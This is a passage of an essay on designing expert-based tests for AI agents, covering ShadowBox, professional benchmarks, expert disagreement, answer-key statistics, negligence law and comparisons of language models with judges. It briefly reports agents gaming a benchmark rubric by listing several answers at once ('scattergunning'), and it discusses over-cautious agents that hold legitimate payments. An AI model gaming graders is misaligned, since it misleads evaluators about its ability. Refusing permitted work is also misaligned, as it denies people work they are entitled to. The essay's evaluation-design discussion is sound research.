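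For each point, the interviewer then asks what she was looking at, what it reminded her of, what else she considered and why she rejected it, and whether a trainee would have seen the problem. Gary Klein describes the method as making several sweeps over the same incident. The repetition helps because people telling a story for the first time often leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

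The cues in her answers go into the test case, and the options she rejected become plausible alternatives to the one she took. Someone inventing a case might never have thought to include calling the number in the e-mail, which would have connected her to the thief.

A clerk who recounts an attempted fraud knows how it ended, so she may remember being more suspicious at the time than she was. Interviewers can check the times she gives against mail logs, but they can't check what she was thinking. They also hear mostly about striking incidents, and an agent that suspects everyone would do well on a test made only of attempted frauds. The test also needs routine cases in which the supplier really had changed banks.

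The idea of making tests from such interviews dates back to at least 1997, when Burke and Hendry applied the method to a recent London Fire Brigade incident and discussed how to use the results in simulation-based assessment (*Decision making on the London incident ground*).

### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, worked out in 2008 how trainees could learn from experts who weren't in the room. Gary Klein later developed the method, now called ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) explains how it works. A trainee reads a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a set of options, usually three to six, and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions, goals to prioritize, cues to watch or information to seek. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts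 ranked the same options and why, and writes down what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed. Where the experts disagree, the trainee may also see a minority view.

Three trials measured how closely trainees came to match the panel. Hintze compared whole rankings, and Klein and Borders counted only matching first choices:

| Trainees | Result with expert feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
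| 29 newly promoted fire officers, one day | 86.9 on the last scenario | 73.6 without feedback |
| About 60 Marines, three hours | 59% on the last scenario, up from 46% on the first | 44% on the last scenario without feedback |
| 30 Army lieutenants, 47 minutes on average | 58% on the last scenario, up from 48% on the first | No comparison group |

All three results were statistically significant, but they measure agreement with a panel. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know whether agreement carries over to the job. The military scenarios had three or four decision points each, so the Marines' gain of 13 percentage points is about half a decision per scenario.

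The choice of panel raises a bigger problem. The military scenarios were about encounters with civilians, and the researchers wanted to teach trainees to seek civilians' trust. They started with eight experts and excluded five whose answers did not fit this approach. Those five had plenty of combat experience but little practice in working cooperatively with civilians. That is a respectable reason to exclude them, but an evaluator should apply it before seeing the answers. The answer key came from the remaining three experts, so it reflected an approach the researchers had already picked, and trainees could have raised their scores by spotting the theme. That is fine in training designed to teach the theme, but it would be a defect in a test.

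Two findings from this work would be useful for testing agents. Klein and Borders asked participants both what they would do and what they thought the panel would do, and many disagreed with the panel. Asking an agent both questions could help show whether it knows what treasurers want to hear but would choose differently. The other finding comes from child protection, where caseworkers tried to conform to the guidelines when they chose among actions. Questions about priorities and cues separated highly skilled caseworkers from ordinary ones much more sharply than questions about actions did.

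ShadowBox has since been used in medicine. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in Scotland's national training for hospital physicians. But that version centers on group discussion, and the evidence for it is what learners said about the sessions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI system with ShadowBox. The nearest work uses situational judgment tests, which ask how someone would respond to a described situation. Employers have long used these tests to select staff. Klein and Borders call ShadowBox a variant of them, although Klein treats the resemblance as superficial in *Situational Judgement Tests vs. ShadowBox*. Language models have done well on some situational judgment tests, as reported in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024).

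In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots a practice paper that British doctors use when applying for specialty training. The chatbots averaged 80.3 percent on items that asked for the three best actions out of eight or more, and 57.2 percent on items that asked them to rank four or five. Guessing explains little of the gap. Random answers would score about 37 percent on the selection items and 21 percent on the ranking items, and correcting for chance, much as kappa does, gives scores of roughly 68 and 46 percent.

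The marking may explain more, because Ahmed and colleagues gave a mark only for an option in exactly the right place. Swapping two neighbors in a list of five therefore loses two of the five marks, so the chatbots may have had the priorities nearly right. However, the answers had been online since 2023, which could have inflated both scores.

### How current benchmarks make professional cases

Most makers of AI benchmarks pay professionals to write cases instead of interviewing them. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate example from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers. Each team of bankers, consultants or lawyers invented a client project, took roles such as partner and analyst, and spent five to ten days carrying it out, with one member playing the client. In one project, consultants planned a wellness company's expansion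 abroad.

The e-mails, spreadsheets and slides from each project make up a "world". The 33 worlds contain an average of 166 files each. The agent gets mail, chat, a calendar and other office tools, but no web search. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that an agent can do only by using those files. Experts who had not worked on the tasks tried 96 of them from scratch and spent an average of 1.37 hours on each. Vidgen and colleagues do not report how many of these attempts would have passed, so the benchmark has no human score to compare with an agent's.

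An agent passes a task only if its output meets every criterion on the task's rubric, which averages about four criteria. In January 2026 the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0 percent of the tasks.

In July, Mercor found that agents were raising their scores by giving several answers at once, because the rubric rewarded any output that included the right one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this scattergunning in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They selected 80 tasks per profession, had experts check that each had a single correct answer, and changed the grading so that scattergunned answers earn nothing. Where a task had been vague, they put the missing preference in an e-mail or document for the agent to find. Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.1 in September with 68.6 percent. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 percent, Gemini 4 Argon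 at 82.4 and Fable 5.2 at 80.1, with overlapping margins of error. Some of the rise in scores since January comes from the clearer tasks.

These are high scores on work that takes a professional more than an hour, but I don't think they measure judgment alone.

A banker might have good reasons to use either the mean or the median in a valuation, but in the revised tasks a message or convention determines which one to use. The agent must still think to look for it. Kimi K3 searched messages in only about 15 percent of its runs, and did much better in those runs. Once an agent has found the preference, though, it has little left to decide. Bennett and colleagues concede that a noncommittal answer is arguably correct when the information is missing. Even in the original set, only 5 of the 160 consulting tasks were strategy recommendations.

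*Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) contains 1,346 tasks in finance, law, health care, education and other fields, collected from practitioners and researchers. Each task has a reference answer and a rubric, usually with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints. When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model scored 66 percent and the average was about 55 percent. The team calls expert problem-solving "inherently ill-structured", yet it kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and dropped those that relied on subjective preference. This makes grading more reliable but probably removes many cases on which competent professionals differ.

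Other developers generate cases by machine. For *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) simulated 23 organizations staffed by language models, then edited some of the resulting assignments into 406 self-contained tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4 percent. *Measure what Matters* (2025) describes machine-written situational judgment tests, a subset of which a psychologist and a patrol officer checked. Such cases are easy to produce in large numbers, and experts can remove the implausible ones. But experts are less able to add a cue that neither they nor the model thought to mention, and the interview is meant to draw out such cues.

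### Four ways to write the judgment out of a case

One APEX-Agents task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using figures from specified sources. The writer has already structured the problem, so the agent only has to find two numbers and divide them. Most of the tasks are harder, but every prompt makes clear what the agent must produce, and the instructions forbid the agent from asking for help. A writer can leave the structuring to the agent by giving it a standing job, such as sending out the day's payments, and having the problem come up during that work.

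The repair makes scoring harder, because agents may work on different problems or do something sensible that the answer key doesn't cover. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that when an agent makes a choice within its written reasoning, someone has to identify the alternatives and the criterion before judging the choice. This is much like marking decision points in an interview.

Written cases also tend to contain every relevant cue and nothing else. If a one-paragraph case mentions that an e-mail arrived this morning, the e-mail matters. Evaluators can fix this by scattering the cues among ordinary files, some of them irrelevant and a few misleading. Building such a set of files takes a team several days, and failures become harder to interpret because the agent may have either missed the cue or misjudged it. Evaluators can partly tell these apart by logging which files the agent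 opened. Some cues, such as hesitation in a supplier's voice, are hard to put in a file.

Listing options, such as telephoning the supplier, reveals how the problem is framed. Klein and Borders acknowledge that preselected options are strong prompts, but say efficient scoring requires them. An open question avoids this prompting, but someone has to grade free text, and respondents no longer rank the same list of options. An easier compromise is to ask the open question first, record the answer, and only then show the options.

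The last problem is that writers often keep or rework questions until current models get them wrong, because developers learn little from a test that every model passes. XpertBench, for example, favored tasks with low estimated pass rates. Suppose a model and a group of treasurers each handle 70 of 100 draft cases soundly, and their failures are unrelated. The writer keeps the 30 cases that the model failed. If the model repeats its mistakes, it scores 0 on the finished test, while the treasurers still score about 70 percent, even though both did equally well on the drafts. The gap would be smaller if the same cases were hard for everyone, or if some of the model's failures were due to chance.

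This makes it risky to infer an "expert-gap" from XpertBench scores, as the XpertBench paper does. Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Writers of APEX-Agents tasks were allowed to test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make the tasks harder. Those three models scored 18.3, 18.4 and 18.4 percent on the final tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the writers had not used, scored 23.0 and 24.0 percent. Revising tasks this way would lower the first three models' scores relative to the others, but the gap might have other causes. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, so it may be more capable. Grok 4, which the writers also had not used, scored only 15.2 percent.

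To fix this, an evaluator can set aside a random share of the drafts before any model sees them, test both people and models on that share, and report those results separately. Many of these cases will be easy. If a model handles 95 percent of them soundly, the evaluator needs 400 cases to see about 20 failures, and has to pay experts to answer all 400.

### The supplier payment, written twice

As a multiple-choice item, the case might read:

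> You process supplier payments. It is 3:20, and the last payment run leaves at 4:00. You owe Harlow Castings $200,000. This morning an e-mail from Harlow gave new bank details. You have called the number in Harlow's contract twice, but no one answered, and you cannot reach your manager. If you don't pay Harlow today, it will stop deliveries and your production line will halt. What do you do?
>
> A. Pay the new account.
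> B. Pay the old account.
> C. Hold the payment and warn the plant.
> D. Hold the payment and ask Harlow's sales office to keep shipping on a promise of payment.

In the item, the calls have already failed, because otherwise nearly everyone would choose to telephone. The item measures which option an agent prefers once someone else has noticed and defined the problem. A treasurer can answer in two minutes, so it is easy to compare people with agents. The evaluator can also change one fact at a time, such as the amount. An agent that holds a $200,000 payment but makes a $200 one is probably taking the stakes into account. An agent that changes its answer when the options appear in a different order is not reliable enough to score on a single run.

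In the file-filled version, the agent gets only a short instruction: "Please get this afternoon's supplier payments out by 4:00." The rest is in the environment:

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mailbox, 600 messages | The new bank details; the plant's warning about deliveries, in another thread; a remark from last spring that Harlow was unhappy with its bank |
| Supplier records | Harlow's old account, unchanged for six years |
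| Contracts | Harlow's telephone number |
| Company policies, 40 documents | A rule that someone must confirm new bank details by phone |
| Calendar | The manager's flight, landing at 6:00 |
| Payment queue | 38 other invoices with nothing wrong |
| Telephone tool | A friendly voice on the number in the e-mail; no answer on the number in the contract |

Here the evaluator can see whether the agent compares the new details with the old record, which number it calls, and what it does when nobody answers. In a matched version, Harlow answers the phone number listed in the contract and confirms the change. An agent that still refuses to pay is too cautious, a fault that a test containing only fraud cases would not reveal.

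The environment takes days to build, and a treasurer might need an hour to work through it, so an evaluator can build far fewer such cases. If good treasurers disagree about whether to hold the payment or pay the old account, the environment can't settle which is better. Running both versions on the same agent helps to locate a weakness. If the agent holds the payment in the multiple-choice item but pays the new account in the environment, it probably knows what to do about a suspicious e-mail but failed to suspect this one.

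## Why experts disagree, and what is then true

An evaluator can carefully recruit ten treasurers, keep them away from AI agents, give them a well-made case and still get three different answers. The evaluator needs to know why the answers differ before writing an answer key, because only some disagreements have a right answer.

### Six physicians and 26 contested cases

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice* (Delshad, Dontaraju and Chengat, 2021) reports a test of MayaMD, an app that tells patients where to seek care, on 50 short patient descriptions. Each had four possible answers: emergency room, urgent care within a day, a primary care doctor within three days, or stay at home. An emergency physician and a physician assistant agreed on only 28 of the 50 cases, and the app agreed with both of them on 24. The researchers gave the other 26 cases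 to six emergency physicians at a different hospital, who were unanimous on nine.

The 26 cases were the contested ones, so nine out of 26 is not an estimate of how often emergency physicians agree in general. The six physicians then discussed all 26 cases and settled on one answer for each. Later, five hospital internists answered all 50 cases and also reached a consensus through discussion. The emergency physicians' answers, combined with those for the 24 undisputed cases, form one complete answer key, and the internists' answers form another. The two keys differ on eight of the 50 cases. In one of them, the emergency physicians sent a 45-year-old heavy smoker with leg pain to the emergency room, while the internists sent him to primary care.

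MayaMD matched the emergency physicians' key on 46 cases and the internists' key on 44. The 46 is inflated because 24 of the cases in that key counted as undisputed only if MayaMD had given the same answer as the two clinicians, so it could not get them wrong. It matched the key on 22 of the other 26.

Physicians disagree even more when they grade free text. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs*, Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023) asked 12 physicians whether the models' answers to 66 real clinical questions matched a consultation service's report and would lead them to the same action. The physicians could agree, disagree or say they were unable to assess. For 35 of GPT-4's 66 answers, no option got more than six votes. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.14 on whether an answer matched the report and 0.09 on whether it could harm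 a patient.

The second kappa makes the physicians look more divided than they were, because most of their answers were "no harm" and kappa can be low when most answers are the same, even if raters usually agree. But some of the disagreement was about what counted as harm, since some physicians treated an invented reference as harmful and others didn't.

### Four sources of disagreement

Delshad and colleagues offer several different kinds of explanation for the disagreement in their study. They think the physician assistant considered fewer possible diagnoses than the physicians did. The descriptions included no physical examination. Urgent care centers in the United States vary in what they can treat, so physicians learn different habits about whom to send there. A few of the internists were also more cautious than the rest.

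| Source | Is there one right answer? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error or noise | Usually | The same expert reverses on a disguised repeat of the case, or concedes a slip when shown it |
| Missing information | Often, but the case as written doesn't settle it | Answers converge once everyone gets the missing fact |
| Schools of practice | Perhaps, if someone could compare the outcomes | Answers cluster by training or workplace, and stay put on repeats and with more facts |
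| Values | Not for the action, though the facts underneath may have one | Experts agree on the facts and the odds and still choose differently |

Nobody ran any of these checks in the triage study, so the explanations are guesses. The checks would not have been hard to run. For example, both groups could have been told that the smoker's foot was warm and had a normal pulse. If the emergency physicians had then chosen primary care too, that would have shown that the original description lacked something they needed.

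Differences in values are the easiest source of disagreement to mistake for another, because people rarely state their values. An evaluator can identify them by asking for a probability and an action separately. Suppose two treasurers both put the chance that the supplier's e-mail is a fraud at 15 percent. One pays, because paying is the cheaper choice when the chance of fraud is below 20 percent. The other holds the payment, because she thinks handing company money to a criminal is worse than losing the same amount to a stopped production line. More facts about the e-mail will change both probabilities, but they won't make her weigh the two losses equally.

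A single disagreement can also have several sources. An expert from one school of thought can make a mistake by that school's own standards. Experts who disagree about values often also disagree about the facts in ways that suit their values, so it helps to have them write down their probability estimates before anyone argues about what to do.

### Voting and discussion

Most evaluators take a vote when experts disagree. If the experts' errors are independent, voting amplifies their tendency to be right or wrong. When five experts each have a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, as might happen with a fraud designed to fool experienced people, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

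Voting makes an answer key more stable. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), three dermatologists each listed up to three possible diagnoses for a case, and the researchers merged the lists by voting. The merged lists had a reproducibility of 0.73, compared with 0.62 between individual dermatologists. This gain in consistency doesn't show that the merged diagnoses were correct, because it would have been just as large if the dermatologists had all learned from the same mistaken textbook.

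When evaluators set the correct answer by majority vote, they also lose the margin, so a case that experts decided three to two looks the same in the answer key as one they decided five to zero. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that this favors AI models that happen to pick the winning label over models that report realistic uncertainty. Evaluators can't always replace the vote with a better test. In dermatology, the usual gold standard is examining a tissue sample under a microscope, and experts who read those samples agree only moderately.

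Unlike a vote, discussion lets experts share information. If one physician remembers that leg pain in a heavy smoker can mean a blocked artery, the others can take that into account. But seniority and stubbornness can also sway the group, and an observer who sees only the final consensus can't tell whether they or the shared information settled the case. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is designed to keep the exchange of information but remove the social pressure. Members answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again.

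However evaluators run the discussion, they should keep the answers each expert gave before it. In the triage study, these individual answers matched the emergency physicians' eventual consensus in 18 to 24 of the 26 cases. A reader who saw only the consensus would see 26 unanimous answers and wouldn't know that the physicians had first disagreed.

### Inferring a hidden answer

Statistical models try to do better than a vote by working out which experts to believe. The standard one comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 with conflicting clinical assessments in mind. It assumes that each case has a true answer that nobody observes, and that each expert has a characteristic pattern of errors. If the experts give answers a₁, a₂ and so on, then

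P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ p(k) × e₁(k, a₁) × e₂(k, a₂) × …

Here p(k) is how common k is among the cases, and e₁(k, a₁) is how often expert 1 answers a₁ when the truth is k. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all possible truths still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose half of all suspicious e-mails are frauds. One treasurer is right 90 percent of the time about both frauds and genuine e-mails, and two others are each right 60 percent of the time. The first answers "fraud" and the other two answer "genuine". The odds of fraud are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1, so under the model the chance of fraud is 80 percent, even though most of the treasurers answered "genuine".

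Nobody knows the error rates at the start, of course. The procedure takes the majority vote as a provisional truth, estimates each expert's error rates against it, uses those rates to recompute the likely truth in every case, and repeats until the numbers settle. It needs many cases, answered by overlapping sets of experts, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each case has exactly one true answer.
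- Once the truth is fixed, the experts err independently of one another.
- An expert's error rate depends on the true answer and not on the particular case.

The last of these assumptions is false in medicine, where some melanomas look like harmless moles to everyone. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's error pattern to simulate nine dermatologists for each of about 25,000 skin images, and calls the assumption a deliberate simplification. Deceptive cases also undermine the assumption of independence, because experts tend to get them wrong together.

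**Shared errors.** Suppose three treasurers on a panel of five have learned the same wrong rule, that an e-mail with the supplier's correct signature block is genuine. Those three always give the same answer, and the model fits the data best by treating that answer as true. It therefore estimates that the three are 100 percent accurate and lowers its accuracy estimates for the other two because they disagree. An ordinary vote would have made the same mistakes on these cases, but it wouldn't have rated the three as reliable.

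Suppose a panel of 13 treasurers judges 100 cases. Seven belong to a school that holds any doubtful payment, and six to a school that pays the last confirmed account. They agree on 60 cases and split on 40. When the model starts from the majority vote, it rates the seven as right in every case and the six as wrong in 40. Replacing one of the seven with a treasurer from the other school reverses all 40 answers, although the payments are unchanged. The model's first assumption rules out the possibility that both schools have a point.

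### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists had a related problem when they wanted to learn what a community believes, such as which illnesses are contagious. Its members know their own culture unequally well, and the anthropologist doesn't know it at all. In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published a solution called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone in the group, that people answer independently apart from that shared knowledge, and that each person's level of knowledge stays roughly the same throughout the questionnaire.

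In the simplest version, a person knows the answer to a question with a probability called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people's agreement, corrected for guessing, then equals the product of their competences. For yes-or-no questions, the corrected agreement is twice the share of matching answers, minus 1.

That is enough to work out everyone's competence without an answer key. Suppose three treasurers answer 200 yes-or-no questions. A and B match on 172 of them, A and C on 163, and B and C on 156. The corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves A's competence squared:

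0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

So A's competence is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The theory then weights their answers accordingly to estimate the answer key.

The method's answer key is the group's shared belief. An anthropologist studying what a community believes about contagion wants to find that belief even if it is wrong. But an evaluator may use the method to learn whether an e-mail is fraudulent. If the treasurers surveyed share a mistaken view, the method will return that mistake as the answer and give high competence scores to those who hold it most firmly.

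Cultural consensus theory includes a check for camps. The analyst looks for separate patterns in the table of who agrees with whom, and by a common rule of thumb the strongest pattern should account for at least three times as much as the next. This check can miss small camps. In a panel of ten, for example, suppose two people from the same school have a corrected agreement of 0.64 and two people from different schools have 0.32. If eight members belong to one school and two to the other, the ratio is about 6 and the panel passes. Even a five-five split passes, with a ratio of exactly 3. Royce Anders and Batchelder later extended the theory to allow several answer keys within one group, which is the better tool if the panel is large enough to support it.

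### Keeping the disagreement in the key

In *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, David Stutz and colleagues (2025) decided against choosing one answer per case. Their experts, all dermatologists, had each ranked possible diagnoses by likelihood.

For example, three dermatologists might diagnose the same rash differently. One lists eczema and then psoriasis, another lists only eczema, and the third lists psoriasis and then eczema. Each diagnosis gets a weight of 1 divided by its place in the list. Scaling each list's weights to add up to 1 and then averaging the lists gives eczema two-thirds and psoriasis one-third. An ordinary answer key would record only eczema.

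Stutz and colleagues treat those weights as uncertain too, since three other dermatologists might have produced different ones. They draw many plausible sets of weights from a statistical model and score the AI system against each. Suppose eczema ranks first in 80 percent of the draws and psoriasis in the rest. An AI that answers "eczema" earns an average of 0.8 for this case, and one that answers "psoriasis" earns 0.2. No system can earn a full mark, which is appropriate when the experts can't settle the diagnosis. The evaluator gets a range of scores instead of one number, but the width of the range depends on how much the evaluator chooses to trust each dermatologist.

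A study of real skin cases found that a large part of the data was substantially uncertain and that ordinary scoring made the AI look better than it was. Common performance measures could change by several percentage points.

Simply sorting cases by how far the experts agreed reveals a good deal. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, report how often the reference diagnosis was among the top three given by an AI system and by dermatologists. These are the results for one of their two sets of cases:

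| Panel of three | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% |

The dermatologists lead the AI by ten points on the clear cases but have no lead on the contested ones. Perhaps the AI is relatively better at hard cases. It is at least as likely that the reference diagnoses for those cases are too unreliable for anyone to match consistently, in which case the bottom row measures skill poorly.

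A distribution over answers suits diagnosis, because the patient has some condition and the experts are uncertain which. It works much less well when experts disagree because they belong to different schools of thought or hold different values. If 60 percent of treasurers would hold the payment, that figure measures how many prefer holding, not the probability that holding is correct. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a medical system can be right only if it is suitably uncertain about ambiguous cases. But an agent with a payment run at 4:00 has to decide whether to pay, however uncertain it is.

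### The courts' answer

Judges have long faced this problem. They have to decide whether a professional was negligent when other professionals testify on both sides, and they usually lack the training to say who is right.

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones in his hips during electroconvulsive therapy for depression. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or had him held down. Some doctors would have used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical professionals accepts as proper, even if another such body disagrees. The jury found for the hospital. Courts have since applied the Bolam test to other professions. In *Maynard* (1984), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court,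 added that a judge may not find negligence merely because he prefers one body of opinion to the other.

A responsible body of professional opinion can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted about 11 spinal specialists as one, out of more than 1,000 surgeons in the wider field. An answer key built from a small panel can easily miss such a minority's view. If 11 surgeons in 1,000 hold a view, a random panel of ten has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

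*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited Bolam, which is open to the objection that it lets a profession excuse its own bad habits. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital and having trouble breathing. A nurse called a doctor, who did not come, and Patrick suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether not doing so would have been negligent. The expert witnesses disagreed. The House of Lords held that expert support is not enough if the opinion cannot withstand logical analysis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The court expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and in Patrick's case it accepted the opinion that favored the hospital.

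The courts later treated questions of values separately. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell each patient about the risks that matter to that patient, even if other doctors would not have disclosed them. The patient decides how much risk to accept, even when doctors agree among themselves.

### The defensible set

The two older cases can be turned into a test for an evaluator's answer key. An action belongs to the defensible set if it meets both of these conditions:

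1. A responsible body of professionals who are competent at this kind of decision would accept it, given the information available at the time.
2. Their reasons fit the facts of the case and weigh its risks and benefits.

Suppose seven of ten treasurers would hold the supplier's payment and telephone, two would pay the old account, and one would pay the new account because the e-mail looks genuine. Holding the payment is in the set, and paying the old account probably is too. If the e-mail is a fraud, the money reaches the real supplier, and if the supplier has closed the old account, the bank will most likely return the money after a delay. Paying the new account fails the second condition because a competent thief's e-mail would also look genuine, so the treasurer's reason doesn't help distinguish a fraud from a real request. It would still fail if six of the ten had given that reason.

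Checking the reasons behind experts' judgments handles shared errors and divisions between schools better than the statistical models do. It is also slower and leaves more to the checker's discretion. The checker needs to know enough about payments to spot a bad reason, and may be tempted to find faults mainly in the other school's views. Having a member of each school check the other's reasoning would help.

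The courts also had a narrower purpose than an evaluator does. The Bolam test determines whether someone fell below an acceptable standard. It doesn't separate an excellent answer from a barely adequate one, so an evaluator who wants to rank strong agents needs to know more than whether each answer is acceptable.

The test refers to what professionals accept from one another. A treasurer with only an hour might reasonably skip searching six years of messages from the supplier, but an agent that can read them all in a minute has a weaker excuse. The set of acceptable decisions may therefore be smaller for an agent than for a person in the same job.

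Each source of disagreement calls for a different kind of answer key. If experts made mistakes, the evaluator should correct them and keep one answer. If they lacked information, a distribution over answers is more accurate, and asking for the missing fact should count as a good answer when the agent has time to ask. If they follow different schools of thought, the key should accept each school's answer. If they differ in values, the evaluator can write the company's own priorities into the case, as *Montgomery* leaves the choice with the patient, or accept every action that some reasonable weighting of the losses would support.

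### When a model follows the law and judges don't

An agent can disagree with the experts without being mistaken, though the habit of counting every disagreement as the agent's mistake is hard to break. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested language models on two cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a war crimes appeal from an earlier study, *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016). The 2016 study varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character was meant to be legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's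 character would, but the 31 judges in the data tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and did not reliably follow the precedent. A group of 91 law students followed the precedent and did not favor the sympathetic defendant.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decided like the students. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 percent of the judges did. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge by telling it that real judges take sympathy into account. It stopped following the precedent, but sympathy for the defendant still had no effect on its decisions. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version of the case, so it also failed to predict what the judges would do.

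The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a much more ordinary dispute. A woman was badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judge had to decide only which state's law applied. In half the cases the judge sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the other half the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived.

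*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which reported the original experiment with 61 judges, found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. The judges' decisions matched the answer key 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5's matched it in all 200 runs.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that matched the key |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
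| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Posner and Saran accept that the 200 runs are 25 repeats by one model of each of eight versions of one case, so they are not comparable to 200 judges. GPT-4.1's score also shows how little we can learn from a percentage. The model matched the key every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, probably because it always chose the state where the two people lived.

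On one reading, the judges made mistakes. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and Posner and Saran think the most common error was misidentifying the state where the plaintiff lived. In the war crimes experiment, about one judge in ten announced a decision that contradicted their own written reasons, which GPT-4o never did. If a legal system is supposed to treat like cases alike, a decision-maker that always does so is better than one whose results look random.

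On the other reading, the judges were doing justice. Only 31 percent of them applied the Kansas limit, though the correct share under the answer key was 46 percent. Random errors would have moved that figure toward 50 percent, but it fell, so something was pushing the judges toward full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such limits, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, soon after these judges took part. This tendency also seems to have been stronger under the South Dakota standard, which gave the judges more discretion, although the numbers are small. Legal realists, who think judges are right to respond to more than rules, would see the model's perfect score as a defect. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law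 students to be judges?"

The two readings fit different halves of the experiment. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it lists several factors and the materials allow a court to depart from the law of the shared home state. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment were there. Bolitho requires this kind of reasoned opinion, so both states' laws are probably defensible, and GPT-5's 100 percent on these cases means it always picked the same one. The Wyoming rule has only one right answer. If we weight the versions of the case equally, judges matched the key about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota, so the gap between judges and model is much smaller on the cases where departing from the key is clearly a mistake.

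Sympathy for a war crimes defendant is harder to defend than dislike of a damages limit. None of the judges mentioned it in their reasons, and nobody can examine a reason that nobody gives. (It isn't hopeless, since a judge could argue that remorse bears on what the man intended at the time.)

Models have behaved more rigidly than people in other cases too. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law. People balanced the two. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, which is good where variation is noise. But if two answers are defensible, a model that always picks the same one will pick it in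 every company and court that uses the model.

When an agent disagrees with the panel, an evaluator can give the experts a disguised repeat of the case, ask them to state the key facts before they decide, and show them the agent's reasons without naming the source. Nobody has yet done this with these judges. Experts who had misread where the plaintiff lived will change their answer. Those who object to the damages limit will probably keep theirs, and the evaluator can then ask them to defend it.

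## Scoring an agent against a panel of experts

When treasurers disagree for good reasons, the evaluator still has to turn their differing answers into a score. Medical schools faced this problem about 25 years ago, when they wanted to examine students on cases that divide experienced physicians. They developed a test that gives some credit for minority answers, and researchers now give it to language models.

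### The script concordance test

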